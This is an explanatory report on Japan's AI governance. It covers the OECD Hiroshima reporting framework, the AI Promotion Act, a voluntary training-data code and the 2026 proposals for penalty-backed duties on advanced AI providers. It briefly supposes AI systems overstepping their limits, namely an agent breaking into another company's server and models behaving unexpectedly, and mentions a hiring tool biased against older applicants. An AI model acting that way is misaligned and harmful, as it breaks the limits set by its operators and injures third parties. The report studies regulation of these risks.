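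If the vendor of the hiring tool uses a small, conventional scoring model, it could skip the Hiroshima section under Version 1.1. Version 1.2 includes the vendor, but the G7 principles it should now follow are still written for advanced AI systems and apply only where relevant. The vendor may have little to do beyond following the twelfth principle's advice on literacy. In MIC and METI's outline of Version 1.2, one slide says that the section covers all AI systems, but another still lists it under "Matters related to Advanced AI systems".

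Quoting the G7 directly removed some mistakes. In the English translation of Version 1.1, several explanations appear under the wrong principle. For example, the advice on technical standards appears under the principle about the world's greatest challenges.

### How the reporting framework works and who takes part

An organisation fills in an online questionnaire about its practices, and the OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name. The questions cover seven themes: identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI content, research, and benefits to society. Organisations can report at any time, and the OECD invites them to update their reports every year.

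At a November 2025 event that the University of Tokyo (2026) summarised, a speaker explained the reasoning behind self-reporting by companies. Some people had doubted that companies would observe the Code. If companies reported on their own efforts, users, markets and policymakers could see the information, and the resulting trust would be good for business.

Twenty-five organisations, nine of them Japanese, reported in 2025. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as NTT, Fujitsu and SoftBank. The total was still twenty-five when the ministries issued Version 1.2 in March 2026.

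The OECD then replaced the questionnaire, launching version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026 alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers under the French presidency. According to the OECD (2026), organisations from seven countries tested the new version, which has separate questions for those who develop models, those who build applications and those who deploy them. It also covers AI agents and is simpler for small companies. This is the main change to the process in 2026, and it affects who is likely to answer the questionnaire, but the Code's 11 actions are the same.

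By late November 2026, the OECD had listed 35 reports under version 2.0, including ten from France, eight from Japan, seven from the United States and four from Canada. No French organisation had reported in 2025, before France held the G7 presidency, so encouragement from the presiding country may matter a good deal. Most of the newcomers, which include the Paris transport operator RATP and the Japanese health technology company Ubie, do not develop the most capable models. Neither Meta nor any Chinese company has reported in either round.

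More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new version, but fewer than half had done so six months later. Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA were among those that had not. Of these five, all but Mistral had reported in 2025. They may still report, since the deadline for inclusion in the OECD's next full analysis is 15 January 2027.

Governments outside the G7 can support the process through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions. Joining the group places no duties on companies. An independent study of the framework recommends opening it to organisations from more of the group's countries, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP. Organisations from India, Israel, South Korea and several smaller EU countries have already submitted reports.

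### What the reports are worth

The first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), used 20 reports. The OECD (2025) summarised the findings positively, saying that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail.

The reports were hard to compare, though. In the OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, participants suggested more structured guidance, because the definition of advanced AI was broad enough to include everyone from leading model developers to small teams with regional language models. The reports also differed in length. An appendix to the independent study *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists ABEJA's report at ten pages, Hitachi's at 18 and Amazon's at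 23.

Version 2.0 should make comparison easier because several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, as the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) explains. Of 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or deploy AI agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach, though some of the other 18 may do so without having mentioned it. Such assessments matter because a model that is safe in a chat window may do damage once it can send emails or delete files.

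All these figures rely on self-reporting by organisations. The OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publication. Recognition under the framework's brand does not certify that an organisation complies with the Code. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) notes that leading AI developers informed the OECD's work on the framework.

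Participants do report benefits. MIC and METI list better coordination between teams working on trustworthy AI, a way to measure governance against international standards, clearer internal communication about governance, and a better view of how resources are divided among risks. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, the software company Salesforce argues that the framework can reduce fragmentation among countries' rules.

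Reporting could plausibly benefit a company internally even if nobody checks its answers. For example, a company that has to describe its incident procedure may discover that it doesn't have one. But the evidence comes from organisations that chose to take part, and nobody has shown that reporting led them to make a system safer. The lack of verification is a much bigger problem for outsiders, because a customer comparing two suppliers can't tell whether the better report reflects better safeguards or only better writing.

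Slides from the University of Tokyo (2025) leave it to civil society, the market, journalists and academics to detect false claims. Outsiders could test whether a company's images carry a watermark, but they are unlikely to be able to check claims about the security of model weights or tests on unreleased models, because the evidence is inside the company. The slides also propose a role for Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), founded in February 2024 to work on evaluation methods and guidance, which could offer templates, tutorials and advice before and after a company reports. This would help small companies in particular to write their reports, but it would not include an audit. The lack of an audit would matter more if governments accepted Anthropic's proposal to let Hiroshima reports count towards legal duties.

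## The AI Promotion Act and the plan to add penalties

Anthropic made that proposal in November 2026, while the Japanese government was preparing its first penalty-backed duties specifically for AI companies. The government plans to add them to the AI Promotion Act, which the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed in May 2025 without any penalties. So far it has only outlined the amending bill.

### The case for soft law

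In the preface to the Guidelines, MIC and METI say they rely on soft law because Japan needs AI to make up for a shrinking workforce, legislation lags behind the technology, and rules with detailed obligations "might inhibit innovations".

Japan's working-age population outside Tokyo has fallen by about 15 million, or a fifth, in 30 years, according to July 2026 slides from the Cabinet Office. The slides also include an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save the labour of about 12 million workers.

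This is a good reason to want companies to use AI, but it doesn't show that the rules should be voluntary. Binding rules might even increase use by making people trust AI more. MIC and METI warn in the same preface that social disagreement over AI's risks could hold back its use, and the Cabinet Office cites public anxiety about those risks as part of the background to the 2025 Act. Small companies may lack the staff to comply with binding rules, which is an argument for exempting them, but it has little bearing on the developers of the most capable models.

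Law does lag behind technology. The government drew up its first AI Basic Plan, which sets AI policy under the Act, in December 2025 and was revising it about six months later. The drafters had in mind the risk of cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to a Jiji Press report summarised in Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The Diet can hardly rewrite a law that often, but it could put a general duty in the law and leave the technical details to regulations, which ministries can change more quickly. Soft law can fall behind too, as the Guidelines did on AI agents.

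Soft law is quicker to make partly because consultation is shorter. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in its *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that it had less than a week to comment on the revised plan. It asked for about a month, and said it had made a similar complaint about a guideline issued under the Act. A rushed consultation does less harm, though, when companies don't have to follow the result.

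The claim about innovation is plausible, but MIC and METI offer no evidence for it in the preface. In a September 2025 lecture, *AIの現状と課題*, Shoji Watanabe attributed Japan's lag in AI development to causes such as shortages of investment, skilled people and training data, and did not list regulation. This suggests that light regulation is not enough to make a country a leader in AI, but it doesn't refute the ministries' claim, since Japan had few AI-specific rules that could have caused the lag.

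A bigger weakness is that the ministries object to detailed duties but conclude that there should be no binding duties. A law can impose a general duty, such as taking reasonable safety measures, and let companies decide how to meet it. The best reply came from a member of the working group that reviewed the Act in 2026, who said, according to 日本時事新聞, that companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether a rule applied to them. A vague duty with a penalty might therefore deter more useful work than a detailed one. That is a reason to keep binding rules narrow and their scope clear.

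### What the Act asks of companies

A government study group did the preparatory work for the Act in seven meetings, starting in July 2024. According to the summary of its interim report (*中間とりまとめ*), the group wanted a suitable combination of existing laws and guidelines, and recommended that the government keep studying whether future risks would need further rules. The Diet passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September.

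Most of the Act concerns the government's own work. It created a strategy headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister belongs to, and provides for the AI Basic Plan. The Cabinet Office also lists support for research, shared facilities, education and work on international rules. Existing criminal law and industry-specific laws continue to apply to AI.

Article 7 requires companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with national and local government measures. The Act has no penalty for refusing, so the state can't enforce this duty.

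Article 13 requires the government to draw up a guideline in line with international norms. The strategy headquarters adopted this guideline on 19 December 2025 to encourage voluntary efforts by everyone involved in AI. Unlike the AI Guidelines for Business, it has a statutory basis and the backing of the whole cabinet, and it is not limited to organisations that use AI in their work. It has not replaced the Guidelines, and like them it carries no penalties. MIC and METI mention it in a footnote to Version 1.2 of the Guidelines.

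Article 16 gives the government its main power over companies. The government can collect information about AI, analyse cases in which improper development or use has violated people's rights or interests, and give guidance and advice based on what it finds. If the hiring tool unfairly rejected older applicants, for example, the government could study the case and advise the retailer to change its procedure. If the retailer ignored the advice, the government could do nothing more under the Act.

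### A voluntary code on training data

The government continued to make voluntary rules after the Act took effect. In August 2026 it adopted a code that urges generative AI companies, including overseas companies that serve the Japanese market, to disclose how they collect training data. *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, a Kyodo report in Japan Today, describes the draft code as based on the Act.

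Companies should publish an overview of the programs they use to gather data online, and should avoid pirate sites. Under certain conditions, they should also tell rights holders who ask whether particular works are in the training data. For example, a manga publisher might ask while preparing a lawsuit over AI-generated images that resemble its own. Companies may withhold trade secrets and security information.

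The code has no penalties, but companies that don't comply should explain why. The government will also publish a list of companies that comply, with links to their disclosures (Amber V, 2026, *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*). *Shimbun Akahata* (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, called the draft toothless and said it left rights holders behind. The criticism is partisan, but the lack of penalties is a real problem, because a company that trained on the publisher's manga without permission has the most to lose by answering and can't be forced to. The public list may work better for the general disclosures, because customers and journalists can see which companies are missing.

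### Why the government reopened the Act

On 9 November 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international conference on AI security that Japan would review its AI rules, including the Act. She had proposed a non-binding framework for AI in 2016.

A working group under the Cabinet Office had begun the review on 28 October. Its seven members include academics, lawyers, a representative of Keidanren and the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA. The Act requires the government to review how the law is working in light of international and social changes, and to take any measures it finds necessary.

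The most direct evidence against the voluntary approach is a sentence in the draft outline that the working group issued on 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞, the working group wrote that some companies had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16. It did not identify the companies or the inquiries. The sentence shows that companies do not always comply with the duty to cooperate, but it doesn't show how often this happened or whether the missing information concerned anything dangerous.

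Members had also found gaps in Article 16 that better cooperation wouldn't close. The article assumes that somebody's rights or interests have already been harmed, so it is doubtful that the government can use it to demand a report when harm is only likely. Industry laws don't help much with models still in development, because they mostly regulate how people use a product. One member thought it might be time to make some disclosures compulsory. Others warned against treating every AI risk as a matter for AI law, and feared that rules Japan couldn't enforce abroad would burden only domestic companies.

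### What the working group proposed

Officials sorted AI by capability and by type of risk, and proposed new legislation for just one of the four combinations:

| | Specific serious risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a certain capability level | New statutory duties | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

The serious risks are those that could cause major disruption to society. They include the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by the AI. The G7's voluntary Code of Conduct already covered most of these risks.

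The draft outline would require providers of the most capable AI services to take measures against these risks and to report serious harm to the government. The government could demand further information, recommend changes and issue orders. AISI, which already evaluates AI models, would get a larger role.

The working group rejected direct penalties for developing or using AI in a particular way. It proposed "indirect" penalties for companies that defy the government. If a provider neglected its safeguards and a criminal used its model to attack a hospital, the provider would face a penalty under the new rules only if it then refused to hand over information or fix the problem as ordered.

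Under this design, the government can order a company to make specific changes, so the law doesn't need a detailed list of safeguards that would soon be out of date. This also addresses much of the ministries' case for soft law. But a company may put off expensive precautions until the government notices, by which time the harm may have happened. The reporting duty would reduce that risk only if companies reported honestly. The working group listed penalties for breaking reporting duties, but in explaining them it mentioned only companies that fail to respond to a government request, so it is unclear whether a company could be punished for hiding an incident that nobody had asked about.

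### What the companies wanted

On 11 November the working group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office withheld Sakana AI's and OpenAI's papers. 日本時事新聞 describes the positions of three of the other four companies.

Anthropic said voluntary efforts by AI companies were "insufficient". It supported clear rules and government oversight only for developers of the most advanced models. These developers would face binding requirements, including reporting serious incidents and producing a risk report every six months. Anthropic also wanted countries to accept the same model evaluation and the same report, so that developers would not have to repeat the work for each government.

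Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that apply before a company releases its AI. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for reporting cyber incidents and to cover mainly cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also asked for safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its country of origin, or whether it publishes its model's weights.

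SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI subsidiary, was mainly worried about fairness and paperwork. It asked the government to request only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. It also said the rules must work equally well for services run from abroad, or the burden would fall on companies in Japan.

The three companies disagreed more about when binding rules should apply than about whether Japan should have any. Google's preference for reports of actual damage would leave out near misses, such as an AI agent that broke into another company's server but did no damage. Such cases could warn a government before something worse happens. The working group gave Google part of what it wanted. Companies would report serious harm after it occurred, but the group also said it was essential for the government to be able to collect information when serious harm was only likely.

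The draft outline also called for protecting trade secrets, keeping the rules consistent with those abroad and covering overseas services, all of which companies had requested. This is weak evidence that their lobbying worked, because members had already raised the problem of overseas companies two weeks before the hearing.

### The outline of 27 November

The working group's parent panel outlined the bill on 27 November, 30 days after the working group first met. Jiji Press (2026) reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* that the government plans to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet. It also reported that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, and that the panel apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

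According to a Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), companies would have to make their AI refuse questions about topics such as cyberattack methods and biological weapons production, and prevent it from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers. If the government found a company's measures inadequate, it would first recommend improvements, then issue an order, and impose a penalty only if the company disobeyed the order.

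The size of the penalties is uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year and on-site inspections, and says the bill will go to the Diet in 2027. Jiji and Kyodo did not give these figures, and the bill could still change before the Diet votes.

The government is still pursuing deregulation. On 5 December, *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that it wants to review more than 16,000 laws and other rules to remove obstacles to AI. In its draft outline, the working group likewise saw no need to change the basic policy of promoting AI.

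### Where Japan would draw the line

The working group's papers compared two foreign thresholds, both based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" from 10^25 calculations. California and some other American states start at 10^26, ten times as many. The EU can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, while the state laws allow civil penalties of up to $1 million. If Faisal's figure is right, Japan's maximum fine would be lower than either.

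The working group would consider whether a model is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm, and whether people in Japan use the service to a certain extent. Japan has not set a numerical threshold. One member pointed out that the computing power needed to train models will fall, so a threshold based on it could miss dangerous models. The assessment would instead depend heavily on AISI's tests of what a model can do. This avoids the problem, but companies would find the results harder to predict, which could cause the uncertainty that members feared.

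The focus on service providers also leaves a gap for attackers who download a model's published weights, because they don't need anyone's service. Members raised the problem of such models whose developer is unknown, but the draft outline doesn't include a clear solution. Enforcement abroad is also unsettled. Japan can order a foreign company to improve its safeguards, but it may have difficulty collecting a fine if the company has no office or assets in Japan.

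The new duties would not cover most companies or most risks. They would not apply to companies and individuals that only use AI, and the working group was inclined to exempt specialised systems with little potential for serious harm. It was also reluctant to impose the same duties on companies that build products on another provider's model, since the original provider would already have to make that model safe.

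Existing laws and voluntary guidance would still govern discrimination, errors and misleading content, even from the most capable models. So the hiring tool's vendor and the retailer would have no new duties to the rejected applicant. If the lab's model were powerful enough to help someone build a weapon, the lab would have to guard against that use, but not against the model's bias towards younger applicants.
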